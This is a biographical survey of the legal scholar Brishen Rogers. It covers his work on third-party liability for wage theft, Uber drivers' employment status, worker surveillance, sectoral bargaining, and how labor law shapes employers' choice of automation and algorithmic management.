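# Brishen Rogers: a career in labor law and workplace technology

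## Union organizing, law school and the first article on wage theft

Brishen Rogers is a professor of law at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. He writes about labor and employment law, especially how workers' power changes when companies reorganize work or bring in new technology to manage it. His scholarship focuses mainly on low-wage and marginalized workers, according to *Data and Democracy at Work* (2025), the Neubauer Collegium's notice of a lecture he gave at the University of Chicago. The California Supreme Court and the European Court of Justice have both cited his work in landmark decisions, according to Georgetown Law. He taught at Temple University in Philadelphia before moving to Georgetown in 2021.

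### From organizing to law

Rogers first experienced labor organizing as an undergraduate at the University of Virginia, where students campaigned for campus workers to receive a living wage, meaning pay that covers the cost of living, which the legal minimum may not. After taking a BA in 1998, he became a community organizer, promoting living-wage policies and affordable housing. He then spent several years on Justice for Janitors, a Service Employees International Union (SEIU) campaign to organize office cleaners. Roosevelt Forward, a policy advocacy group, describes his role in the labor movement in those years as "strategic campaigner".

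Rogers went to law school because of his organizing work. He told Georgetown Law (2021) that the main lesson of those years was how little the law protected workers who tried to organize, and he wanted to understand why. After graduating from Harvard Law School in 2006, he went back to work for a labor union, this time as an attorney, and then chose an academic career. Platform.coop, a site about worker-owned online platforms, lists his next post as Climenko Fellow and Lecturer on Law at Harvard, a position for people preparing to become law professors. He then took the job at Temple.

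Rogers's complaint about the law concerned the right to organize, yet his 2010 article was about unpaid wages. The janitor's position connects the two.

### Who employs the janitor

A janitor who cleans an office tower at night may work for a cleaning contractor paid by the tower's owner. Like most American workers, the janitor is employed at will, the US default rule that lets either side end a job at any time for any lawful reason. The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), the 1935 statute that governs union organizing and collective bargaining in the private sector, prohibits an employer from firing a worker for organizing. It also requires the employer to bargain with a union that a majority of the workers have chosen.

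Those duties fall on the employer, which here is usually the contractor, but the owner decides how much money there is for cleaning. If the janitors unionize and the contractor raises its price, the owner can end the contract and hire one of many competitors. Coburn (2024), in *Supply-Chain Wage Theft as Unfair Method of Competition*, cites a count of more than 850,000 janitorial companies in the United States. The janitors may then lose their jobs even though their employer never fired them for organizing. The NLRA also restricts picketing against businesses other than the workers' own employer, which limits how the janitors can pressure the owner directly.

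Under the NLRA, whether the owner is also an employer depends on the control test. In *Redefining Employment for the Modern Economy*, Rogers (2016) describes it as a test of who plans the tasks, gives the orders and monitors the performance. Judges weigh facts such as the worker's skills, the method of payment, the length of the relationship and whether the firm can dismiss the worker at will. An owner who asks only for clean floors by morning and leaves supervision to the contractor has a good chance of not counting as an employer.

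Rogers objects that judges developed the test for a different problem, in cases where a worker injured a stranger and the stranger sued the "master" for the "servant's" carelessness. Asking whether the master could have directed the servant's conduct makes some sense in those cases. It is a poor way to decide who should be responsible for low pay, because a firm can hold wages down through the contract price without directing the workers.

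The economist David Weil later used the term "fissuring" for the wider pattern, in which a company moves work outside through subcontracting, franchising or independent contracting but keeps much of the control. The National Employment Law Project's *Who's the Boss* (2015) reports that janitors' wages fell 7 percent after outsourcing. It also found that, across a group of heavily contracted industries, 25 percent of workers reported minimum wage violations and more than 70 percent did not receive overtime pay. The organization, which campaigns for low-wage workers, says its evidence that unclear legal status is a cause of the low pay is anecdotal.

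### The argument of the 2010 article

Rogers published *Toward Third-Party Liability for Wage Theft* in the *Berkeley Journal of Employment and Labor Law* in 2010. Wage theft means paying workers less than the law requires. The third party is the firm that buys goods or services from the workers' employer, such as a building owner.

Contractors in cleaning, farm labor and garment sewing need little capital to start, so they are small and numerous and compete hard on price. Many are judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to pay what a court orders. Rogers reasoned that such a contractor often does best by paying the going wage, even when it is below the legal minimum. If the law is enforced, the contractor can, in words Coburn quotes, "declare bankruptcy, or close up shop and vanish."

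Other scholars' figures fit this account. In *Taking the Employer Out of Employment Law*, Glynn (2011) cites Weil's calculation for a garment contractor with 35 workers. Given the odds of an inspection and the median civil penalty, breaking the minimum wage law had an expected cost of $121 and a benefit of $12,205. Workers who sue and win may still collect nothing, while the buyer gets a lower price. According to a study that Coburn cites, California employers paid only 17 percent of wage judgments between 2008 and 2011.

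Congress had already faced this problem when it passed the Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA) of 1938, which sets the federal minimum wage and overtime rules and restricts child labor. Drawing on the legal historian Marc Linder, Rogers pointed out that the law's drafters knew garment firms hid behind penniless middlemen. They defined "employ" to include "to suffer or permit to work", where "suffer" means tolerate. Under this suffer-or-permit standard, a firm employs anyone it allows to work, even if it doesn't direct them. The phrase came from state child labor laws, which applied to a business even when an independent contractor had hired the children, as the National Employment Law Project's *Amicus Brief Salinas v Commercial Interiors* (2016) recounts.

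Rogers relied on Benjamin Cardozo, the New York judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, for how much a firm has to know before it "permits" something. In a child labor case from before the FLSA, Cardozo read the words to cover a business that could have discovered the unlawful work through "reasonable diligence" and could have made reasonable efforts to stop it. On this reading, the tower's owner could be liable for a contractor's wage violations even if it hadn't supervised anyone.

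For a time the Supreme Court also took a broad view of employment. In *Rutherford Food Corp. v. McComb* (1947), a slaughterhouse had brought in a contractor who hired, paid and supervised the workers who boned the meat. The Court held that the slaughterhouse employed them too, because their work was one step in a continuous process that its own employees otherwise carried out. Lower courts then turned the decision into different lists of factors. The National Employment Law Project's *Contracted Work Policy Options* (2015) counts two factors in one appeals court's test and five plus another eight in a different court's, and criticizes the tests for producing opposite results for seemingly identical working relationships.

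Rogers traced the problem to the control test, which judges had started using again. They did so more in practice than in stated doctrine, since the Supreme Court still acknowledges that the FLSA covers people whom the common law would exclude. But judges kept looking for a true meaning of "employment" that exists prior to any statute. Building on Noah Zatz's work on prison labor, Rogers argued that no such meaning exists, and that what judges take for the natural meaning is mostly nineteenth-century master-and-servant law.

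His remedy has two steps. A court would first ask whether the defendant bought goods or services produced in violation of the FLSA. If so, the defendant would be liable for failing to take reasonable care to ensure compliance. This is ordinary negligence reasoning from tort law, and it turns Cardozo's "reasonable diligence" into a general duty for commercial buyers. Workers would not need to prove that the buyer employed them.

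What reasonable care requires would depend on the firm. The National Employment Law Project's 2015 guide, which takes much of its summary from Rogers's article, lists what a court might examine:

- Knowledge: whether the buyer knew or should have known that the contractor was judgment-proof, that the price was too low to cover lawful wages, or that workers had already complained.
- Power: the buyer's size in its market, and the length and nature of its relationship with the contractor.
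- Precautions: whether the buyer chose well-funded contractors, required written proof of compliance, held back payment when problems appeared, audited payrolls or made unannounced visits.

An example with invented figures shows the difference this would make. Ten janitors each work 2,000 hours a year in one building. At $7.25 an hour, the federal minimum in 2010, the contractor owes them $145,000. Supplies and overhead cost another $20,000, so nobody can do the job lawfully for less than $165,000. The building's owner accepts a bid of $130,000. After overhead, the contractor has $110,000 left for wages, so it pays $5.50 an hour and leaves the janitors $35,000 short. They sue and win, but the contractor has only $4,000 in the bank.

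If the control test governs and the owner never directed the cleaning, the janitors collect $4,000 and lose the other $31,000. Under Rogers's proposal, the owner has bought services produced in violation of the FLSA, and anyone who multiplied the hours by the minimum wage could have seen that the price was too low. A court would make the owner pay the missing $31,000 unless it had taken serious precautions. If the owner had instead paid $170,000 and audited the payroll, but the contractor had forged the records, the owner would probably have taken reasonable care, and the janitors would still not recover all their wages.

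### Reception and objections

Michael Fischl, a labor law scholar, reviewed the article in December 2010 for Jotwell, an online journal in which academics write about recent work they like. Praise was therefore guaranteed, and Fischl disclosed that he had been a fan since reading a draft. The review is more useful for connecting the article to James Atleson's 1983 work, which showed that judges read old common-law assumptions into labor statutes, for instance by letting an employer's property rights override the explicit right to organize. Fischl credited Rogers with extending that insight to the earlier question of who is an employee. Employment at will is part of the same history. Courts once gave the right to fire at will constitutional force and used it to strike down state laws against contracts that barred workers from joining unions.

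The National Employment Law Project expects opponents of such a duty to object to its cost, arguing that garment production would move abroad, that building owners would replace cleaners with machines, and that small firms could not afford to monitor anyone. Rogers's design answers the small-firm objection best. Because the duty grows with a firm's power to prevent violations, a dominant buyer would have to do much more than a small intermediary. A buyer could also require its contractor to cover any liability. That promise is worth little from a contractor with $4,000, which gives the buyer a reason to choose a more financially sound one. The objections about machines and offshoring are harder to dismiss, but they are largely objections to enforcing the minimum wage at all, since the savings at risk come from paying less than the law allows.

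Timothy Glynn, a law professor at Seton Hall, objected instead that the proposal was too weak. He called it an important addition to the literature but grouped it with reforms that cost too much to enforce and leave buyers ways to avoid risk. In the example of the forged payroll, workers would have to litigate what the owner knew and did, and might lose. Glynn proposed strict liability, under which a commercial buyer pays for violations in the production of any goods or services it buys, however careful it has been. That would protect the janitors better, but it would also hold firms liable even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Coburn, comparing the two schemes in 2024, found Rogers's negligence standard easier to defend.

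Feasibility is the more serious weakness, as Rogers conceded. Congress could write the duty into the FLSA, or judges could adopt it by reinterpreting the existing text. He thought that persuading courts to do so "might be quite difficult" because it would mean reworking a large body of case law. Some courts had already rejected a similar claim under state negligence law. In *Flores v. Albertson's* (2003), janitors sued several supermarket chains for failing to prevent a cleaning contractor's violations, and a federal court in California ruled that the FLSA displaced the claim. Ten years later, however, another judge in the same district let warehouse workers bring a negligence claim against Walmart over its choice of warehouse operator.

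In 2019 the federal appeals court for the western states rejected both theories in a case brought under California law by employees of a McDonald's franchisee. According to the summary on Justia, a legal database, the judges accepted that there was arguably evidence that McDonald's knew about the wage violations. They still held that it had not suffered or permitted the work and had too little control over the workers' employment to be a joint employer, and they rejected the claim that it owed the workers a duty of care.

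## Temple University: employee status, Uber and workplace monitoring

By 2015 Rogers was an associate professor at Temple's Beasley School of Law, and he still held that rank in July 2018, when Temple Law School's *3 Ways Trump's Supreme Court Pick Could Transform U.S. Labor Law* (2018) noted one of his press appearances. He taught torts (the law of accidents and other civil wrongs), employment discrimination and global labor law there, according to Platform.coop. A biography from his Temple years, the University of Texas School of Law's *Brishen Rogers*, also lists a visiting professorship at Washington University in St. Louis and a fellowship at the European University Institute in Florence. He drew on tort law in his writing on employment, first using the concept of negligence in the wage-theft article and later applying tort law to Uber.

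### From janitors to drivers

In his October 2016 brief for the American Constitution Society, a progressive legal organization, Rogers treats both subcontracted janitorial work and Uber driving as cases of fissuring. A subcontracted janitor has a legal employer, even if that employer has no money, but an Uber driver has none if the company is right that its drivers are independent contractors. The issue for drivers is misclassification, which means treating workers as independent contractors when the law would count them as employees.

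Rogers's first article on Uber, *The Social Costs of Uber* (2015), was fairly friendly to the company. It examined how Uber's growth would affect passenger safety, discrimination and working conditions. Critics said Uber was cheap only because it ignored the rules that taxis had to follow. Rogers agreed that this was unfair and partly explained the low prices, but he also saw real savings, as the economics blog Conversable Economist pointed out in *Uber What Are the Real Economic Gains* (2015). An app can match a driver with a nearby passenger faster than a radio dispatcher can, and the matching improves as more people sign up.

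In a hypothetical example, a taxi driver who carries passengers for 25 minutes of each hour at $1.60 a minute takes in $40. An Uber driver who carries them for 40 minutes can charge $1 a minute and take in the same amount. Rogers did not know how much of Uber's low fares came from savings like these and how much from skirting regulation or subsidizing drivers.

He also expected Uber to be easier to regulate than taxis, which, like janitorial work, often involved a chain of companies. In many cities the owners of taxi licenses leased them to management companies, which leased them to cab companies, which leased cabs to drivers, and regulators had to work through the whole chain. Uber dealt with its drivers directly. In *Whether and How to Regulate Uber and Lyft* (2015), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Rogers compared it to General Motors, a giant that could set terms for hundreds of thousands of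 people at once. When a taxi drives past a Black passenger, only the driver and the passenger know, but Uber kept records that it could use to identify a driver who kept refusing such passengers and close the account.

In the same August 2015 post, Rogers wrote that he had got the drivers' legal status "slightly wrong" in the essay, because two federal judges had refused to throw out lawsuits by Uber and Lyft drivers who said they were employees. He was still undecided. Many drivers were dissatisfied, but many others worked part-time in cars they already had and liked the arrangement. He suggested holding the companies to some employment duties and exempting them from others, but within a year he had taken a much firmer position.

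### Whether Uber employs its drivers

The lawsuits arose under California law, which presumed that anyone providing services to a business was an employee unless the business proved otherwise. Courts weighed the business's evidence on control and thirteen other, overlapping factors. Rogers (2016) found in *Employment Rights in the Platform Economy* that the facts supported both sides.

| Factor | Toward employee | Toward independent contractor |
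|---|---|---|
| Control | Uber told drivers to dress professionally, text the passenger before arriving and keep the radio off or on soft jazz or public radio | Drivers chose when, where and how long to work |
| Length of the relationship | Some drove for years, and Uber could apparently end the contract at will | Others drove only briefly |
| Skill | GPS directions replaced knowledge of the streets | Drivers used some business judgment about hours, areas and routes |
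| Investment | Uber's spending on technology dwarfed the price of a car | Drivers supplied the car and could use it for other work |
| Place in the business | Rides were the core of what Uber sold | Uber described itself as a technology company |

In March 2015, Judges Vince Chhabria, in the Lyft case, and Edward Chen, in the Uber case, both ruled that the drivers' status could not be settled without a trial. Chhabria wrote that a jury would be "handed a square peg and asked to choose between two round holes." Chen counted a driver's car as a significant investment, but Chhabria did not.

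Rogers thought more fact-finding would not help, because the tests don't settle how much control is enough or why control matters. Asking whether workers depend economically on the company does little better. A lawyer who works full-time on one client's case depends on that client but is not the client's employee, and unequal bargaining power is common throughout a market economy. He wanted courts to approach employment as they approach the duty of care in tort law, where they openly consider whether it would be fair to make one person responsible to another.

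He based his standard of fairness on neo-republican political philosophy, in which people are free only if nobody holds arbitrary power over them. His "anti-domination principle" covers two situations, which he took from the legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman. In dyadic domination, one party holds arbitrary power over another, as a master does over a slave even if the master never interferes. Structural domination comes from the market as a whole, when workers have so few skills in demand that they have to accept bad conditions from one employer or another. Under the principle, courts should presume that a worker in either situation is an employee.

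Rogers argued that Uber drivers were in both. The company could drop them at will, and it had cut fares and raised its own share without notice. Evidence from the lawsuit showed managers looking for accounts to deactivate because business was slow and they had too many drivers. Most adults could do the work, so drivers had little bargaining power. He concluded that "Uber is not a hard case" and that a judge could declare the drivers employees without a jury.

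Courts could do this without a new statute. They could read the existing factors as a narrow exception for a skilled worker who has real capital and an independent business and is hired for a short, specialized job, and count everyone else as an employee. Rogers applied the same reasoning to retailers that use subcontracted janitors.

The principle is better at explaining why low-wage workers need protection than at identifying who should provide it. Rogers admitted that it draws no clear line. A self-employed house cleaner with ten regular customers may also have a weak position in the labor market, but it would be odd to call each household an employer for that reason. The case against Uber is stronger when it rests on the relationship between the company and the driver, since one company set the fares and could end the driver's work.

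Rogers also considered the cost of employee status, which one journalist put at more than $4 billion a year for Uber. He thought higher fares were justified, partly because riders seemed relatively well off. His evidence for that is thin. The survey he cites found that over a quarter of US users were in the top quarter of incomes, so users may not have been much richer than the country as a whole. He was more sympathetic to the worry that early costs would keep Uber from building the large network its efficiency depended on, but he replied that another company could use the same technology, charge more and pay drivers decently.

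### A third category of worker

The leading alternative came from Seth Harris, a former acting US labor secretary, and the economist Alan Krueger. In a 2015 paper for the Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, they proposed a new legal category of "independent worker" for people who find customers through an intermediary such as Uber. These workers would be protected against discrimination and have the right to bargain collectively, which independent contractors generally lack. They would not be entitled to the minimum wage, overtime, unemployment benefits or workers' compensation.

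Their best argument is that a minimum wage requires counting hours, and drivers' hours are hard to count. A driver may run errands with the app on while waiting for a ride, or have Uber and Lyft open at the same time. It is unclear whether that time counts as work and, if it does, which company should pay for it.

Rogers replied that employers had long kept records for workers who are on call or have slack periods. Federal law already distinguishes people who are "engaged to wait", who count as working, from those "waiting to be engaged". Uber sometimes guaranteed drivers an hourly amount, which suggests that it could count hours when it wanted to. Only 14 percent of platform workers used more than one platform, and Rogers suggested that Uber could require its drivers to work for it alone. But such a rule would take away some of the flexibility that Harris and Krueger had found was a large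 part of what drew drivers to Uber.

Rogers's best argument against a new category for platform workers concerns its effect on other workers. Only about 0.5 percent of American adults worked through online platforms in a given month, but if Congress created a category with fewer rights for them, other companies could move ordinary employees into it. Courts would also have to draw two unclear lines between categories instead of one. Ontario already had a "dependent contractor" category, but it was defined by dependence on the client, a concept that had failed to settle American cases. OnLabor's *Do We Need an Independent Worker Category* adds that Harris and Krueger gave only a cursory argument for their premise that drivers were not employees.

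In the brief, Rogers asked Congress to widen the definition of employment instead. He wanted one bill to address misclassification, subcontracting and franchising together across the federal laws on wages and hours, discrimination and collective bargaining. Most of the people it would affect did not work through apps. David Weil, then the head of the Labor Department's wage and hour division, had estimated that fissuring, the term for such arrangements, affected more than 29 million workers in just five industries, including janitorial work.

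In the 2016 article, Rogers accepted that tying benefits to a job served neither workers nor employers well. He preferred to have progressive taxes fund health care, unemployment insurance and job training. Employers would keep the duties that only they can carry out, such as paying the minimum wage, keeping the workplace safe and bargaining with a union. He didn't expect Congress to make this change, and he considered employer-paid benefits the next best option.

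Rogers also wanted Uber drivers to have the right to unionize under the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA). In a 2019 memo, the General Counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, took the position that the drivers were independent contractors. The Economic Policy Institute explains that this left them without the law's protection, because nobody can appeal such a memo and workers cannot take their own NLRA cases to court.

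### The ABC test and two court citations

California went the other way. The Supreme Court of California's *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2018) concerned a courier company that had converted all its California drivers from employees to independent contractors in 2004 to save money. The drivers sued under the state's wage orders, regulations on minimum pay, hours and breaks that use the suffer-or-permit standard. Taken literally, that standard would make a shop the employer of any plumber it called in to fix a leak. The court therefore adopted the ABC test, which presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring firm proves all three of these points:

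- A: The worker is free from the firm's control and direction, both under the contract and in fact.
- B: The work is outside the usual course of the firm's business.
- C: The worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

The plumber is a contractor, because plumbing is not the shop's business and the plumber has an independent one. A seamstress who makes dresses at home from a clothing company's cloth and patterns is an employee under part B, even if she sets her own hours. An Uber driver probably is too, unless Uber can persuade a court that its business is software rather than rides. The firm loses if it fails any one part, so a judge can start with B or C and may never have to decide how much control is enough. The court wanted a predictable test, and it worried that firms could arrange working conditions to get around a long list of factors. Its ruling applied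 only to claims under the wage orders.

Georgetown Law is right that the California court cited Rogers in a landmark decision, but the court cited him on the purpose of wage orders, not the ABC test. It wrote that wage orders help workers support their families and give them "a modicum of dignity and self-respect", and it referred readers to his 2014 article, *Justice at Work*. In the article, Rogers defends minimum wage laws as a means to social equality. Many economists would rather raise low incomes through tax credits, but Rogers answers that low wages also lead people to treat one another as unequal. The court drew on other sources for the ABC test: a New Jersey decision, Weil's book on fissuring and an article about ABC laws in other states.

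The European citation is less substantial. It appears in a footnote to an advisory opinion that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar wrote before the European Court of Justice ruled, and not in the Court's judgment. In *Asociación Profesional Elite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL*, Szpunar (2017) considered whether Uber provided transport, which national governments could regulate, or an online service, which European law largely shields from national restrictions. He concluded that it provided transport. The footnote lists *The Social Costs of Uber* among academic writings on how the company operates. Szpunar expressly set aside the question of whether the drivers were employees.

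Szpunar did, however, describe how Uber managed its drivers through financial incentives and passenger ratings instead of a supervisor's orders. He thought this could be at least as effective.

### Three uses of monitoring

Rogers wrote about that kind of control in *Worker Surveillance and Class Power*, a 2018 post for a blog on law and political economy, a school of legal scholarship that studies how law and economic power shape each other. The post described three ways companies can use data about workers to weaken them. Rogers took his main examples from Uber because he considered it typical.

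One is to automate scarce know-how. A driver who knows which streets clog up in the rain has a valuable skill. With GPS data from millions of trips, Uber can predict the best route and give it to any newcomer, so experienced drivers lose their advantage and the company can pay less without replacing drivers. Rogers argued that a rational firm choosing which tasks to automate has reason to start with the skills that give workers bargaining power.

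Companies can also get people to work harder or longer for less. Uber knows where its drivers are and how much each has earned, so Rogers suggested that it might send extra rides to those who seem about to log off, though he gave no evidence that it did. This would keep more drivers on the road and shorten passengers' waits. Uber would lose nothing, because it pays drivers only when they are carrying someone. In a hypothetical example where each ride pays $10, if extra drivers cut a driver's hourly rides from three to two, hourly pay falls from $30 to $20. His more ordinary examples from other industries are devices that track truck drivers' speed and checkout systems that show how fast each cashier works.

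The third use, data-driven fissuring, connects the post to his earlier work. Economists have long explained employment partly by the difficulty of monitoring contractors. A company that can't tell whether a contractor is doing a good job may prefer to hire employees and pay them enough to make them want to stay, even though employment brings legal duties. Uber's software and passenger ratings let it oversee a huge contracted workforce cheaply, so it has less need to employ anyone. Rogers thought the drivers had a strong claim to be employees, especially under the ABC test, but he did not expect Uber to reclassify them until courts, legislatures or public opinion forced it to.

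Rogers granted that monitoring can make work more efficient, and he favored giving workers a say over it instead of sharply restricting the data. But he thought it could also make it easier to outsource work in office buildings. If janitors use electronic badges or thumbprint locks, a building manager can see when each one enters and leaves a floor. The manager can then tell how fast the contractor's staff are working without sending a supervisor. The ABC test helps janitors less than drivers because janitors already count as employees, but only of the contractor.

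## The Roosevelt Institute and a theory of workplace technology

While teaching at Temple, Rogers became a visiting fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. He had already worked with the institute on unconditional basic income and on how technology was changing work, according to Temple Law School. As a fellow, he was to develop new forms of collective bargaining. He held the post by August 2018 and still used the title in September 2020. The institute's *Current Fellows* page now lists him as a former fellow.

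### Bargaining for a whole industry

Rogers's main report on bargaining was *Rebuilding Worker Voice in Today's Economy* (2018), written with Kate Andrias, then a law professor at the University of Michigan. Andrias and Rogers named outdated labor law as the chief cause of the fall in private-sector union membership, from almost 35 percent of workers in the 1950s to less than 7 percent. The NLRA excluded more than a million farmworkers and two million domestic workers, along with independent contractors and many low-level supervisors. Employers could make covered workers attend anti-union meetings and could keep union organizers off the property.

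The penalties were also weak. An employer that illegally fired someone for organizing usually had to do no more than reinstate the worker and pay lost wages, minus whatever the worker had earned elsewhere. Suppose a company fires an organizer who makes $600 a week. The organizer immediately finds work at $500 a week and wins the case two years later. The company owes about $10,400, which may be far less than a union contract would have cost it.

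Andrias and Rogers wanted Congress to extend labor law to all workers, make it easier to form a union and strengthen the right to strike. Their most ambitious proposal was sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate basic terms for a whole industry instead of one company. This would address the janitor's problem. If every cleaning contractor in the city has to pay $18 an hour, a building owner can't save money by switching to one that pays $14, so the contractors have to compete on quality or efficiency.

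They described two ways to do it. Committees of worker and employer representatives could recommend wages for an industry, and the Labor Department could make them binding. Congress had created similar committees in 1938 under the Fair Labor Standards Act and abolished them in 1949. Alternatively, unions could gain the right to bargain and strike across an industry, perhaps with a government process for setting minimum terms if talks failed.

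The committees are more practical when so few workers belong to unions, but they leave the final decision to the government and don't give janitors a representative in their own building. Andrias and Rogers therefore wanted sectoral bargaining to supplement workplace unions. They acknowledged that, historically, strong unions had come before sectoral bargaining. That is a serious difficulty for a plan to revive weak unions, and they did not expect Congress to adopt their plan soon. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the report in a labor platform that promised sectoral bargaining, according to Roosevelt Forward.

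### Two means and two ends

Rogers's other project for the institute concerned technology. *Beyond Automation* (Rogers, 2019), a working paper published that July, argued that automation was not a major threat to workers and probably would not become one soon. Rogers was more concerned that labor law let companies use information technology to gain power over their workers.

He developed the paper into a law review article, *The Law and Political Economy of Workplace Technological Change* (2020). The institute's summary of the working paper begins with automation, but in the article the argument about automation has become one part of a general theory of how law influences the technology employers choose.

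Rogers's theory separates what a technology does from what an employer uses it for. He identified two new means: automation, which uses machines for tasks that workers used to perform, and algorithmic management, which uses data and algorithms to hire, schedule, direct, monitor or discipline workers. An employer can use either one to raise productivity or to increase its power over workers and hold down labor costs.

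| | To raise productivity | To gain power over workers |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Robots carry shelves to Amazon's warehouse workers, who no longer have to walk around to find goods | A light shows the worker which bin to reach into, so almost anyone can do the job with little training |
| Algorithmic management | Software matches applicants with jobs that suit their skills | Software tracks each worker's pace and issues warnings or dismissals without a supervisor |

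Rogers defines productivity as more output from the same input. A faster metal press raises productivity, but making workers run the old press faster does not. He adapted the distinction from the economist Samuel Bowles, who held that employers use technology to become more efficient, to let less-skilled people do the work, and to watch workers more closely. Rogers counts the last two uses as power-augmenting.

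The light on the bin probably serves both ends by speeding up the work as well as making workers easier to replace. Rogers accepts that employers almost always pursue both to some degree and claims only that the law affects the balance between them. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because the same device can raise output and lower pay.

If employers pay well partly because they can't easily check people's work, cheap monitoring should push wages down. Rogers cites a study by Chen Liang and colleagues that examined Freelancer, an online marketplace for contract work. After Freelancer introduced software that tracked keystrokes and similar activity, the price of projects paid by time fell by almost 7 percent. But clients also became more willing to hire newcomers, so greater competition among freelancers may explain some of the fall.

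Rogers illustrates automated discipline with documents from a dispute between Amazon and a worker it had fired. According to the documents, the company had dismissed around 300 people at one warehouse in a year for low productivity, more than a tenth of the staff.

### What the law lets a warehouse do

In Rogers's theory, law affects technology in two ways. It facilitates new technology by letting employers collect data about work, claim rights in what they build from the data and install equipment without workers' agreement. Walmart, for example, patented a system for listening to conversations near its checkouts. The law also channels technology toward cutting labor costs. Because US employers can fairly easily speed up work, lower pay or move jobs to contractors, they have good reason to buy technology that helps them do so.

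Suppose a warehouse gives its pickers, who collect the goods for each order, handheld scanners that time every item. At a non-union site in the United States, managers can introduce the scanners without consulting anyone. Privacy law offers little help because the main claim against a private employer requires an intrusion that is "highly offensive to a reasonable person", and timing someone's work is unlikely to qualify. Under employment at will, the company can fire a picker who complains alone.

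If several pickers protest together, the NLRA protects them from retaliation even though they have no union, but the company doesn't have to change its plans. The pickers lose this protection if they work slowly in protest, because the National Labor Relations Board ruled in 1950 that workers who did this were trying to set their own terms. Even a company that wants to discuss the scanners may violate the NLRA if it does so through a staff committee, since the law prohibits employer-dominated unions and the Board has applied the ban to committees that an employer set up to handle complaints.

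At a unionized US site, an employer must bargain before it introduces monitoring devices that would change how it disciplines workers. Rogers draws this rule from the National Labor Relations Board's decision in *Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1997). A union might accept scanners, for example, on condition that nobody is fired over one slow shift. Call center unions have negotiated similar limits on when employers can turn on monitoring software and when they can discipline workers based on its data.

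But the duty to bargain requires only that both sides meet and negotiate in good faith, so the company doesn't have to agree to anything. If the talks fail, the pickers can strike, but the company can permanently replace people who strike over pay and conditions, under a rule that dates to the Supreme Court's decision in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938). It can hire only temporary replacements if the workers are striking over its unfair labor practice, such as an unlawful refusal to bargain about the scanners.

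The union has a weaker right to negotiate if the company later uses the scanner data to design robots that replace half the pickers. Under *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), the company must bargain over that decision only if the benefit to labor relations and collective bargaining outweighs the burden on the business. Rogers objects that this test does not weigh the workers' own interests. The company must still bargain over the effects, such as severance pay or transfers to other sites.

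These were the rules when Rogers wrote in 2020. The two Supreme Court precedents bind the Board, so only the Court or Congress could change them. The rule on monitoring is easier to change because the Board can overrule its own decisions. In 2014, for example, it gave employees a right to use their work email to discuss pay and working conditions, and in 2019 it took that right away.

At a German warehouse with a works council, this elected body represents the pickers whether or not they belong to a union. It can bargain over scheduling, job cuts, and technology that increases the employer's ability to monitor workers. It can't call a strike, but the pickers don't have to win a union campaign to get a say. German unions also bargain at the industry level, which reduces conflict over wages within individual warehouses.

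Rogers offers some evidence that such rights affect how companies use technology. Virginia Doellgast found that American call centers relied on narrow tasks and tight discipline, while German ones gave workers broader skills and more discretion, partly because works councils had limited monitoring. Simon Jäger and colleagues found that German companies under a stricter form of codetermination, which gives workers a role in corporate governance, used more capital relative to labor.

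Not every comparison Rogers cites supports the theory. Maarten Hermans and Miet Lamberts found that Belgian retail had changed much as American retail had, despite very different labor institutions. Stronger rights may give workers more influence over technology without changing which technologies employers choose.

### Whether competition would prevent it

Mainstream labor economists would expect competition to limit the problem. In the textbook account, a company that chooses less productive technology loses business to its rivals, and workers it underpays leave for better jobs. Employers would then have little opportunity to adopt technology just to gain power.

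Rogers's historical counterexample is the nineteenth-century industrialist Cyrus McCormick, whose story he takes from a 1980 article by Langdon Winner, a scholar of the politics of technology. McCormick installed pneumatic molding machines that cost more and worked less precisely than the best ones available. According to Rogers, the machines let McCormick keep a union out of his plant.

The story illustrates the motive well, but it does not refute the economists. Rogers says the machines cost more in the short term. If McCormick later saved enough on wages, they were a good investment, and competition would have given him no reason to remove them. One factory also cannot show how often employers make such choices.

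A better argument for Rogers is that competition rewards low costs, which don't always come from high productivity. Suppose an experienced picker earns $20 an hour and handles 100 items, for a labor cost of 20 cents an item. Under a new system, an untrained picker earns $16 an hour and handles 90 items, for a labor cost of just under 18 cents an item. The new system gives the company an advantage over its rivals even though each worker handles fewer items an hour.

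An economist could reasonably reply that many examples of deskilling, including the lights on Amazon's shelves, are efficient because they replace scarce skills with more common ones. That argument is less convincing for monitoring that makes the same people work faster for the same pay, since workers in a competitive labor market could demand more money for the extra effort or leave. Rogers points to growing evidence that many employers face little competition for workers, which makes leaving harder. His theory depends heavily on that evidence. He doesn't estimate how much of the growth in inequality comes from power-augmenting technology.

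### The case against an automation wave

Rogers was responding to forecasts of much greater disruption. Carl Benedikt Frey, Michael Osborne, the writer Martin Ford, and former SEIU president Andy Stern had all described automation as a major near-term threat to work. Some forecasters expected cheaper data and computing power to produce AI that would become as capable as a human brain and then keep improving.

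Rogers replied that companies usually automate tasks, not whole jobs. He sorted tasks into three categories taken from the economist David Autor. Routine tasks, such as data entry or fitting a bolt on an assembly line, follow fixed rules, and machines had already taken over many of them. Abstract tasks require judgment, creativity or persuasion. What Autor calls manual tasks require people to adapt to their surroundings and deal with others in person, as home health aides, cooks and janitors do. Low-wage service jobs consisted largely of manual tasks, which machines still handled badly.

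The economic data also showed no sign of a wave of automation. If robots were replacing workers quickly, output per hour should have been rising fast. Instead, it had grown by about 1.3 percent a year over the previous decade, compared with 2.8 percent from 1945 to 1970. In manufacturing, where automation had historically been easiest, it had grown by 0.4 percent a year. US unemployment had been below 4 percent before the pandemic.

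Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that from 1990 to 2007, each additional industrial robot per thousand workers eliminated three to six jobs in the local labor market and reduced wages by 0.25 to 0.5 percent. Rogers considered these effects relatively modest and cited the Economic Policy Institute's objection that the study had not fully accounted for jobs created elsewhere.

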